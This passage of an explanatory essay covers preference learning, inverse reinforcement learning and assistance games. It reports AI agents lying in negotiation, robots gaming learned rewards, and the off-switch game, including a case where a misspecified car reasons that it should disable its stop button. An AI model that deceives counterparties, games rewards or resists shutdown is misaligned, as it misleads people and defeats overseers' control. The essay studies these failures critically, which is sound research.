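One of the test products was a bottle of cologne that had cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer's budget was $56. Before training, the buyer told the seller that $56 was its maximum and paid $56. After training, it opened at $10, worked up to $30 and told the seller, "I can go no higher," although its budget allowed another $26. The seller accepted, and the buyer earned a reward of 0.79.

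Many people would call this ordinary haggling and be pleased with the saving, but others wouldn't want an agent to say false things in their name, especially to someone they hope to deal with again. Liu and colleagues' reward is the same for both principals because it depends only on the price, the budget and the cost.

### When people have a reason to mislead

In the game with the hats and balls, B can also gain by lying. Suppose B claims to want the hats most, then pretends to be reluctant to give them up in return for the book. B now gets the book and the balls and scores 10 points instead of 9, while A gets the hats and scores 6 instead of 10.

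Konishi and colleagues' opponent model assumes that remarks are broadly truthful, so it would fail on this lie. Hats are worth nothing to B under two of the three candidates, including the true one, so the probability of both would drop to zero. A would become certain that B mostly wants hats, and no later offer could change that. Konishi and colleagues propose adding a measure of how reliable the remarks are. If A assumed that one remark in five names an item at random, the same opening offer followed by the lie would leave the three candidates at 32, 36 and 32 per cent. A would be about as uncertain as it was at the start, but it could still learn from B's next offer.

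Another approach is to change the rules so that negotiators do best by telling the truth. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) defines a strategy-proof mechanism as one in which telling the truth is a best response whatever the others do. The classic example is a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. This is harder to achieve in bargaining. *Used Car Salesbots?* cites Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem that, when the buyer and the seller each have a private limit, no voluntary system that makes honesty the best strategy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. Better opponent models don't remove this problem, and may give people more reason to hide what they want.

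Language models do misstate their preferences when it benefits them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ranked possible partners under several sets of rules. Under the Boston mechanism, which people can manipulate by ranking their options dishonestly, agents that misreported got partners they liked better and left other agents worse off. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models made up claims about their alternatives while bargaining.

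*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) found more honest behaviour in a game where an adviser and the recipient of the advice have different interests. By default, eight models gave advice from which the recipient could work out all the information the models had. Honesty also had the higher payoff in this game, so the result is weak evidence about how the models would behave when vagueness has the higher payoff.

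In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu et al., 2026), 66 people negotiated with a humanoid robot that read their faces. When the robot adapted to each person's expressions, it got better results for itself and people conceded more, though the people's own results didn't change significantly. People can control their words more easily than their expressions, so someone who avoids naming their limit may not realise that they are still giving the robot evidence about it.

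A principal who cares about honesty could have a language model judge each practice negotiation for it, as Kwon and colleagues did for style. *Trilemma* (2026) studies agents for which honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task conflict. It counts both false claims and misdirection, where an agent uses only true statements to substitute another reason for the real one. A judge told only to look for false statements would catch a false "I can go no higher" but miss misdirection. Which bluffs are acceptable depends on norms shared with the other side as well as on the principal's preferences.

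Honesty doesn't require an agent to reveal everything. The untrained buyer revealed its $56 budget and lost the whole saving, and a principal could reasonably complain that it had broken a confidence. An honest agent could have offered $30 and declined to discuss its limit. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* measures the effect of such disclosures by comparing negotiations with and without them. Retraining Liu and colleagues' buyer with a penalty for false claims about its budget would show how much of its success depends on bluffing.

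## Does behaviour show what a person really prefers?

Negotiators sometimes hide what they want, but people's preferences can be just as hard to infer when they aren't hiding them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. People often underestimate how long their work will take, a bias known as the planning fallacy. A learner that doesn't allow for this bias might infer that the student likes working through the night.

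Behaviour comes from preferences together with a way of choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as:

π = p(R)

A person's policy π depends on their reward function R and the human model p, which describes how they turn what they want into actions, including the effects of skill, forgetfulness and bias. Any pair of p and R that produces the right π is enough to predict what a driver will do, but acting on the driver's behalf requires the right R.

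### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Suppose the learner has the right human model and unlimited data. Several rewards will usually still fit, which is called partial identifiability. Some of them differ in ways that hardly matter, such as by a constant added to every reward. A less obvious difference is potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and the potential Φ is any function that gives a number to each state. Along a trajectory, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

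[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

All trajectories from the same starting state change by the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be 10 on the motorway and 0 elsewhere. Joining the motorway then adds 9 to the driver's reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which discounts to 9 and cancels the gain. A driver with this reward seems to love joining motorways and hate leaving them, but takes the same routes as a driver with neither feeling.

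Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy. Without more knowledge of the environment, rescaling the reward is the only other change guaranteed to preserve it. Programmers use shaping to give a learning program hints, and hints of the wrong form cause bugs. For example, a program that earns points for moving towards a goal but loses none for moving away can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

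Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a person who chooses by a version of the maximum-entropy model:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The number λ measures how random the person's choices are. The policy fixes the first term. The function v gives the value of each state, and any v will fit the policy. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v. A model of a junction with ten states and three actions has 30 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so ten numbers stay undetermined however long the learner watches.

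*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) did the same for several kinds of evidence. The table assumes unlimited data and, where people make errors, a known β.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Full policy of someone who always acts optimally | Everything except which actions are best |
| Full policy of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
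| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Boltzmann errors | Potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for unreachable events |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with Boltzmann errors | Only the rewards for impossible events |
| Comparisons of fragments, without errors | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |

How often a person errs shows how strongly they prefer one option to another, whereas error-free choices show only which one they prefer. Someone who picks the faster of two lane changes 98 per cent of the time cares more about speed than someone who picks it 60 per cent of the time. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends on the errors following the Boltzmann rule exactly.

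Ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the evidence would lead the robot to do the same thing. If the robot only has to find the best policy for the environment in which the learner collected its data, nearly every kind of evidence Skalse and colleagues studied is good enough. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain. If we know only that someone would rather arrive early than on time, and on time than late, we can't tell what risk of being late they would accept for a chance of being early.

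### When the road changes

Suppose a car slips 10 per cent of the time on a certain icy patch. One driver's reward is +1 for a clean crossing and −9 for a slip. Another driver, who enjoys skidding, has a reward of −1 for a clean crossing and +9 for a slip. The average reward for crossing is 0 for both, so they behave identically on this road. If colder weather raises the chance of slipping to 50 per cent, the average becomes −4 for the first driver and +4 for the second, and a car that had learned the second reward would seek out ice.

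Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner can't tell how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, the learned reward can imply almost anything wherever the probabilities of those outcomes change. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that none of the standard human models, even when correct, guarantees the right behaviour under new dynamics or a new discount rate γ, though a new starting position doesn't cause this problem.

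The ambiguity shrinks when the learner sees the same person in different conditions. One winter's day at 50 per cent would distinguish the two drivers. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments that differ enough, or in some cases two discount rates, determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the reward is the same in both cases. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same question for two and three experts.

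Without such data, a designer has to choose among the rewards that fit. The designer can guard against the worst of them, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that this can make the robot too cautious and takes a lot of computation. They recommend using the average, or "reward centroid", instead, and derive a formula whose value a program can estimate from recorded demonstrations alone.

Averaging is a sensible default, but it can cancel out preferences that matter. If the two drivers' rewards were the only ones that fitted, the average would give 0 to both a clean crossing and a slip, so the car would have no reason to avoid skidding. Almost anyone would rule out the second reward because they know that people dislike skidding, which they didn't learn from the recorded crossings.

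### A driver who always does the worst thing

All of this assumes that the learner knows the human model. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. Suppose a driver at a junction always goes first and never yields. At least three explanations fit:

| How the driver chooses | Value of going | Value of yielding | Prediction | Best action on the driver's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | 1 | 0 | Goes | Go |
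| Picks the worst action | −1 | 0 | Goes | Yield |
| Always goes, whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Goes | Either |

The second driver has the opposite preferences and the opposite way of choosing, so the two minus signs cancel and both drivers behave the same way. This is still true when their choices include random errors. Under the Boltzmann rule, a driver with β = 1 who values going at 1 more than yielding goes 73 per cent of the time, and so does a driver with β = −1 who values going at 1 less than yielding.

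More observation can't settle what a person really prefers, because every pair of a reward and a human model has a mirror image that predicts the same behaviour in every environment. If the human model is free to vary, any reward fits any behaviour. Whatever a robot then does, its loss under some reward that fits is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Turning p and R into −p and −R adds only a couple of minus signs, so both explanations are about equally simple. The third explanation may well be simpler than the true one, because it has to describe only the behaviour. A realistic account also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. For instance, it has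 to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

That last step is less well supported than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the mirror image is about as simple, given a reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the realistic account is complex.

We know that drivers don't try to do badly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this knowledge comes from something other than the drivers' behaviour. They call such knowledge a normative assumption, and note that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational. A weak assumption, such as "people usually do fairly well by their own standards", rules out the second driver. But it isn't enough to determine whether a driver who yields one time in four is being courteous or looking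 at a phone, which an engineer is likely to need to know.

### What if the human model is slightly wrong?

Every practical model of human choice is misspecified, meaning it differs from how people actually choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a mostly accurate model can be enough to infer a mostly accurate reward, depending on the kind of error the model makes and on what counts as accurate.

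Skalse and Abate (2022) showed that the Boltzmann model leads to the right optimal policy as long as, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. This holds even if the pattern of their errors is nothing like the Boltzmann rule. By contrast, the model that assumes perfect behaviour isn't robust to any misspecification.

With unlimited data from one person, an incorrect β is also harmless in this analysis, because it only rescales the reward. But if the car has only one observation to tell two types of driver apart, β can determine whether it should go or yield.

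A learned reward should ideally rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, since a robot may not be able to carry out the best policy. Skalse and Abate measured this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or in the model of the environment can put the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, a distance they describe as very large.

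Potential shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose a driver has a discount factor of 0.9 and no preference between roads, but the learner assumes a factor of 0.89. The learner could infer a reward of 890 for joining the motorway and −1,000 for leaving it a step later, because these cancel at 0.89. At 0.9 they add up to −10, so a car that planned with the driver's real discount factor would take detours to avoid motorways.

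The example depends on extremely large rewards that almost cancel out, so a designer could exclude it by keeping rewards small or allowing only a few features. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward. A driver who goes 50.1 per cent of the time and one who goes 49.9 per cent of the time have opposite preferences, but telling them apart would take an enormous amount of data. Confusing them does little harm if they are nearly indifferent, but it could matter a great deal if they care a lot and choose very erratically.

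Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found a bad case, in which a human model that is almost right everywhere leads to a huge error in the reward. But to construct it, they had to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They then proved that, under certain conditions:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

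The divergence is between the assumed behaviour and the person's real behaviour, and halving it halves the limit on the error. The constant c comes from the main condition, log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems. But when Hong and colleagues tested several biases, including one derived from real people's play, in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, slightly wrong models did not produce large errors.

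The two groups disagree less than it seems. Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee, and Hong and colleagues mostly ask what usually happens. They also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues compare the parameters of the rewards, and Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can have nearly the same parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues say that some new environments would magnify a small error in the reward, so they can't guarantee how well a robot will behave in an unknown environment. Improving the human model is therefore probably worthwhile, but it doesn't make a learned reward safe to use in every environment.

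### What does a comparison measure?

Learning from comparisons also requires a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that they choose the trajectory with the higher total reward. But someone watching a short clip of a car may also consider whether it is doing the right thing, given where it needs to go.

Suppose a car is approaching its exit. In clip A it cruises past the exit, which earns 5 for comfort but leaves nothing to gain afterwards. In clip B it brakes and changes lanes to take the exit, which earns 2 and leaves 10 to gain. Regret measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible course:

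regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

The best total from the start is 12, so the regret is 7 for clip A and 0 for clip B. At β = 1, a person who compares total reward picks A 95 per cent of the time, while a person who compares regret picks B 99.9 per cent of the time.

W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They found that it predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and that rewards learned with it led to behaviour that better matched people's preferences.

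If people compare regret but the learner assumes they compare total reward, the learner credits the braking with the 10 points beyond the exit. This does little harm on the same road, because the car still takes the exit. But if roadworks close the exit, the car may still brake for it. Skalse and colleagues' theorems about comparisons assume that people compare total reward, so they don't directly apply to people who compare regret.

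### Learning the biases as well

If no fixed human model is right, a learner could try to work out the human model from data. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had known biases. One planned only a few steps ahead, and others were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Two were hyperbolic discounters, who give too much weight to rewards that are close. (Many people would wait 31 days for $110 rather than 30 days for $100, but some of them take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.)

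To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They then added one of two further assumptions:

- The learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. It trains a neural network to imitate how the person plans in those tasks, then uses the network to infer the reward in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The learner starts with a network that plans well and adjusts the network and the rewards together.

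Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network was an imprecise planner, and its errors reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases raised it. An exact model with slightly wrong assumptions did better, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. Neural networks have improved a lot since 2019, so the gain may now outweigh the loss, but an extra assumption is still needed.

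In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues found that inference in random environments and a driving task was much worse when the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality but the person was irrational in a different way. In many cases, though, the learner only needed to know the kind of bias and could be wrong about its strength. A learner that allowed for short-sightedness but modelled it incorrectly still did significantly better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

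According to Hong and colleagues, the same work shows that a learner can infer more from an irrational person than from an optimal one, provided it knows how the person is irrational. The reason may be illustrated by one of Shah and colleagues' simulated people, who knows that a small reward along the way will tempt them and so takes a longer and more dangerous route to a bigger one. The detour reveals that the small reward is tempting and that the person wants the bigger one more, whereas an optimal person would walk straight past the small reward and reveal nothing about the temptation.

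### Drivers who don't notice everything

Resource rationality could predict biases instead of listing them. It assumes people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, so that many apparent errors come from sensible shortcuts. This leaves far fewer models of people to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it can solve the whole problem, because working out which circumstances our shortcuts suit is very hard, and an explanation based on evolution would have to assume that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

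Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, apply the idea to driving. In their model, a driver notices only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others weren't there. Each set of objects C has a value:

value of C = expected reward from planning with C − number of objects in C + bias

A driver overtaking a car should notice that car and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked at the side. Drivers also have habits of attention, which the bias represents. Someone from North Dakota probably looks out for ice, while someone from southern California might not. The driver chooses which set of things to notice by the Boltzmann rule, and the learner infers the biases from the resulting trajectories.

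Banerjee and colleagues compared this with IRL on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. They simulated a driver who habitually ignored ice and often drove over either of two patches between the cones. IRL assumes that the driver has seen the ice, so it needs another explanation for this behaviour. The researchers gave IRL the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, change the discount rate and make the driver more erratic. Even with the best fit, the predicted driver mostly visited only one of the two patches and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A wrong human model can therefore spoil prediction as well as specification. The bonus would be worse as a specification, because a car given it would seek out ice that the driver had missed.

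They then tested the method on ten traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings and 215 simulated drivers, each with different biases in which vehicles they noticed. The method reliably recovered the biases from 80 trajectories per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

This was a favourable test because the simulated drivers followed the model that the learner assumed, noticed one other vehicle at a time, and never changed what they were attending to. The learner was also given their reward, so it didn't have to distinguish a bias from a preference. Biases about dangerous objects were harder to estimate in the grid, because drivers paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits. The obvious next step is to try the method on human drivers while tracking their eyes, which would show whether they had looked at the ice.

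### Which ambiguities matter?

A car that drives for someone on the same roads in the same conditions needs to know only the best action in each familiar situation, so it doesn't matter whether the learned reward includes a love of joining motorways or the wrong value for a slip. The main requirement is Skalse and Abate's condition that people choose the best action more often than any other.

People's behaviour often reflects what they prefer, but not always. Most people in the rental-car study stopped at the yellow light even though accelerating had the better expected outcome, and many drivers follow the car in front more closely than they would want if they were passengers. More data about these people would make a learner more confident in the wrong reward. A close match between the old task and the new one therefore solves the problem of shaping but not bias.

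The details of a learned reward start to matter when conditions change. Designers often know which changes are coming, such as winter or a closed exit, so they can collect evidence in those conditions or check what the reward implies for them. The scale of the reward also matters when a car weighs one person's interests against another's, as in a merge.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps less than one might hope. Skalse and colleagues point out that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so varying the environment may be more useful than adding another type of question. To separate a bias from a preference, the evidence has to show what caused the behaviour. If a driver yields less often with their phone switched off, distraction probably caused the extra yielding when it was on. If the driver watches a recording of themselves yielding and says they would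 do it again, they probably yielded out of courtesy.

Both tests rest on the normative assumption that people's choices show their preferences better when they are paying attention or have had time to think. This seems safe for phones and junctions, but less clearly so for the people who gave up an average of one point to build a stable tower of cups. They might make the same choice after any amount of thought, and people disagree about whether it is a mistake.

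## What should a robot do while it is unsure what people want?

A self-driving car has to keep driving even when it can't tell whether another driver yielded out of courtesy or distraction. Robots usually maximise the reward that best fits the evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even methods that track uncertainty while learning a reward typically treat the reward's predictions as true once training ends.

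### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a robot chooses among equally good trajectories, and the score its learned reward gives each one has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The robot picks the trajectory with the highest score, which is probably an overestimate. The overestimate averages 1.5 with ten trajectories to choose from, 3.2 with a thousand and 4.9 with a million, so a more thorough search finds larger errors. In practice, the errors also tend to be largest for trajectories unlike any in the training data.

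In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the damage from misidentified rewards in three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding someone with a spoon and scratching an itch on someone's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to answer 52,326 comparisons, so the answers contained no human error. They trained a neural reward model on the answers, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

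| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons the learned reward predicted correctly | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| Success of the policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Learned reward's score for the first policy | 3.4 | 124 | 10.3 |
| Learned reward's score for the second policy | 45.0 | 277 | 16.6 |

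The last two rows show that the training algorithm worked, because the bad policies did score higher. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the model learned that moving the spoon further back is better, when it should have learned to move it closer to the mouth. Both rules move the spoon towards the mouth, but the first keeps moving it back until it is behind the person's head.

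A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons was a poor predictor of the behaviour it produced. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the answers, some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data. This had helped in the traffic and blood-glucose experiments described earlier, but here it made performance worse because the penalty was itself a learned estimate that the policy could exploit.

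Real robots have the same problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose model that scores camera images against a written instruction and was trained on comparisons of trajectories. *Robometer* gave low scores to attempts that achieved little, but scored opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one.

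According to the formula behind DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each trajectory's original probability by exp(R/λ), so a group of trajectories becomes more likely if it scores well above the rest. The fourth column below applies this formula to each group's average score, with λ set to 0.5 to give about the right amount of change.

| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Predicted share | Share after training |
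|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Training replaced some ineffective attempts with successes and others with confident mistakes. In trials on a real arm, the success rate rose from 11 to 18 per cent, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose from 8 to 24 per cent. An engineer who tracked only successes would have missed the increase in mistakes. A policy trained on the simulator's own record of success opened the wrong drawer in 10 per cent of trials.

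Luo and colleagues fixed this particular error, though the fix required knowing about it first. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its place, rendered the images again and scored the new images. The robot then gained nothing by opening the wrong drawer, and on the real arm the rate of that failure fell to 11 per cent with no loss of success.

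Other robots have exploited the judge's limited view. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells how a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements, learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the judge was a vision-language model, whose scores rose throughout training on a nut-assembly task even though the robot never completed it.

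### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed building the robot's uncertainty into the problem it solves. Their model, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human H and a robot R. It consists of:

- a set of states S
- a set of actions for each player, Aᴴ and Aᴿ
- the probability T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) of each next state, given what both players do
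- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on them
- a distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and parameters
- a discount factor γ.

At the start, the human learns θ and the robot doesn't. Both then act at every step, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. They share one objective:

maximise E[R(s₀, aᴴ₀, aᴿ₀; θ) + γR(s₁, aᴴ₁, aᴿ₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, aᴴ₂, aᴿ₂; θ) + …]

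The definition keeps θ fixed, so it leaves out preferences that change during the game.

A robot that copied a person who makes coffee every morning would make coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it would bring the coffee to the person, because its goal is to maximise the person's reward. Ordinary IRL can easily be changed to do the same. The more important difference is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, while the person in an assistance game has a reason to teach the robot.

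Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Person's items are worth | The robot then makes | Robot's items are worth |
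|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

An expert working alone would make two staples, but a person who is thinking about the robot gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. A robot can therefore be misled if it reads a teacher's actions as ordinary work, or ordinary work as teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that takes a teacher's actions at face value does better than a robot that expects teaching from a person who isn't teaching. If a designer is unsure which kind of user to expect, taking actions at face value seems the better default.

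The robot can also ask questions. Asking is an action like any other, and is worthwhile when the answer should improve the shared reward enough to outweigh the burden of asking. A robot playing this game has no reason to ask a question whose answer wouldn't change what it does, whereas a robot that chooses active queries for information gain might ask it.

### When should a robot let someone switch it off?

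A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when uncertainty removes that reason. The robot can take a given action at once, propose it and let the person decide, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which, but the robot doesn't. If the person never errs, they allow the good action and stop the bad one:

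act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. They then allow the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e:

defer: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Deferring to someone who is wrong 10 per cent of the time is worth 5. If the person is wrong 40 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once. At higher error rates, the robot does better by ignoring the person.

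Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The proof depends on the person's decision giving the robot information about whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off at random half the time, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to act.

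Their other results concern people who make mistakes. In their example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants has a stronger reason to defer but is less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

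### Treating a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also human behaviour, so a robot can learn from it in the same way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests the robot where there is only grass and dirt, but it later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't cover.

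Inverse reward design assumes that the engineer probably chose a reward that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃)

Here w is the list of true weights, and φ̃ is the average feature total that a robot following the written reward would collect in the test environment. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer w. Since φ̃ contains no lava, the written reward provides no evidence about the true weight on lava. The robot therefore can't conclude that lava is harmless from its weight of zero in the engineer's code.

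Suppose the robot must choose between two routes while it is unsure how people value lava. Each step reduces the reward by 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the way round takes eight steps. The robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely.

| | Direct route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −4 | −8 |
| Worst-case reward | −14 | −8 |

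A robot that maximises the average reward walks into the lava, just as the averaged reward in the icy-road example gave a car no reason to avoid skidding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case. In simulation it mostly avoided lava, even when it had no lava detector and only raw sensor readings. It did less well when the engineer had written the reward in terms of a classifier's labels. Such a reward isn't a weighted sum of the raw readings, so the robot had more trouble finding weights on those readings that would produce the same behaviour as the engineer's reward.

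By the same reasoning, the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined are decent evidence of what their designers want on the roads they tested, but very little evidence of what they want on black ice. A robot that plans for the worst case, however, would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava, and a car that treated every new road surface this way would often fail to move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer further questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up.

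### What if every hypothesis is wrong?

The case for deference assumes that the robot gives the true reward function some probability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's error in the reward model can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Suppose a self-driving car's model of its passenger's preferences has no feature for cyclists. The car estimates that a turn is worth either +10 or +4 to the passenger, with equal probability, so turning at once has an expected value of 7. But a cyclist is in the way, and the turn is actually worth −10. The passenger reaches for the stop button. The turn is good under both of the car's hypotheses, so the car can only interpret this as a mistake. If the passenger mistakenly stops a good turn with probability e, the car calculates that deferring to the passenger is worth 7(1 − e). This is less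 than 7 whenever e is above zero, so by the car's reasoning it should disable the button.

When a pedestrian swerved for no apparent reason, Fisac and colleagues' robot lowered β and kept its distance, which was safe. But lowering β doesn't help in the off-switch game, because a lower β means that the person errs more often, which gives the robot more reason to overrule them.

One reply is to give the robot more hypotheses. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot with missing features obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more, so designers should include too many features rather than too few. This is sensible, but nobody can list everything a passenger might care about.

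Carey prefers systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It proves that no single reward function can guarantee a standard list of shutdown-related properties across a broad class of environments. It therefore uses several rewards in strict order of priority, and the robot considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. The car's stop button would then work regardless of what the car had inferred about the passenger. The toddler could also stop the car, which seems acceptable if it stops somewhere safe.

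### Should deference fade as the robot learns?

Let p be the probability that the action is good, and keep the stakes at +10 and −10. For p above one half, the comparison becomes:

value of deferring − value of acting = (10p − 10e) − (20p − 10) = 10(1 − p − e)

The robot should defer when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At p = 0.99, it should overrule anyone who errs more than 1 per cent of the time. When a bad action would do more harm, the robot should defer even to people who err more often. If the loss from a bad action is 100 instead of 10, the limit at p = 0.99 rises to about 9 per cent.

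*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that this kind of deference fades as the robot becomes more certain. If the robot's 99 per cent confidence is accurate, overruling the person is better for them on average. But that confidence comes from the same model that chose the action. The scratching robot's reward was correct on about 93 per cent of new comparisons, yet it scored a policy that almost always failed above one that almost always succeeded. More observation of people can't remove all doubt about what they want, so a robot that becomes almost certain has relied on its designers' assumptions. Fading deference is therefore a bug in most robots that anyone could build soon.

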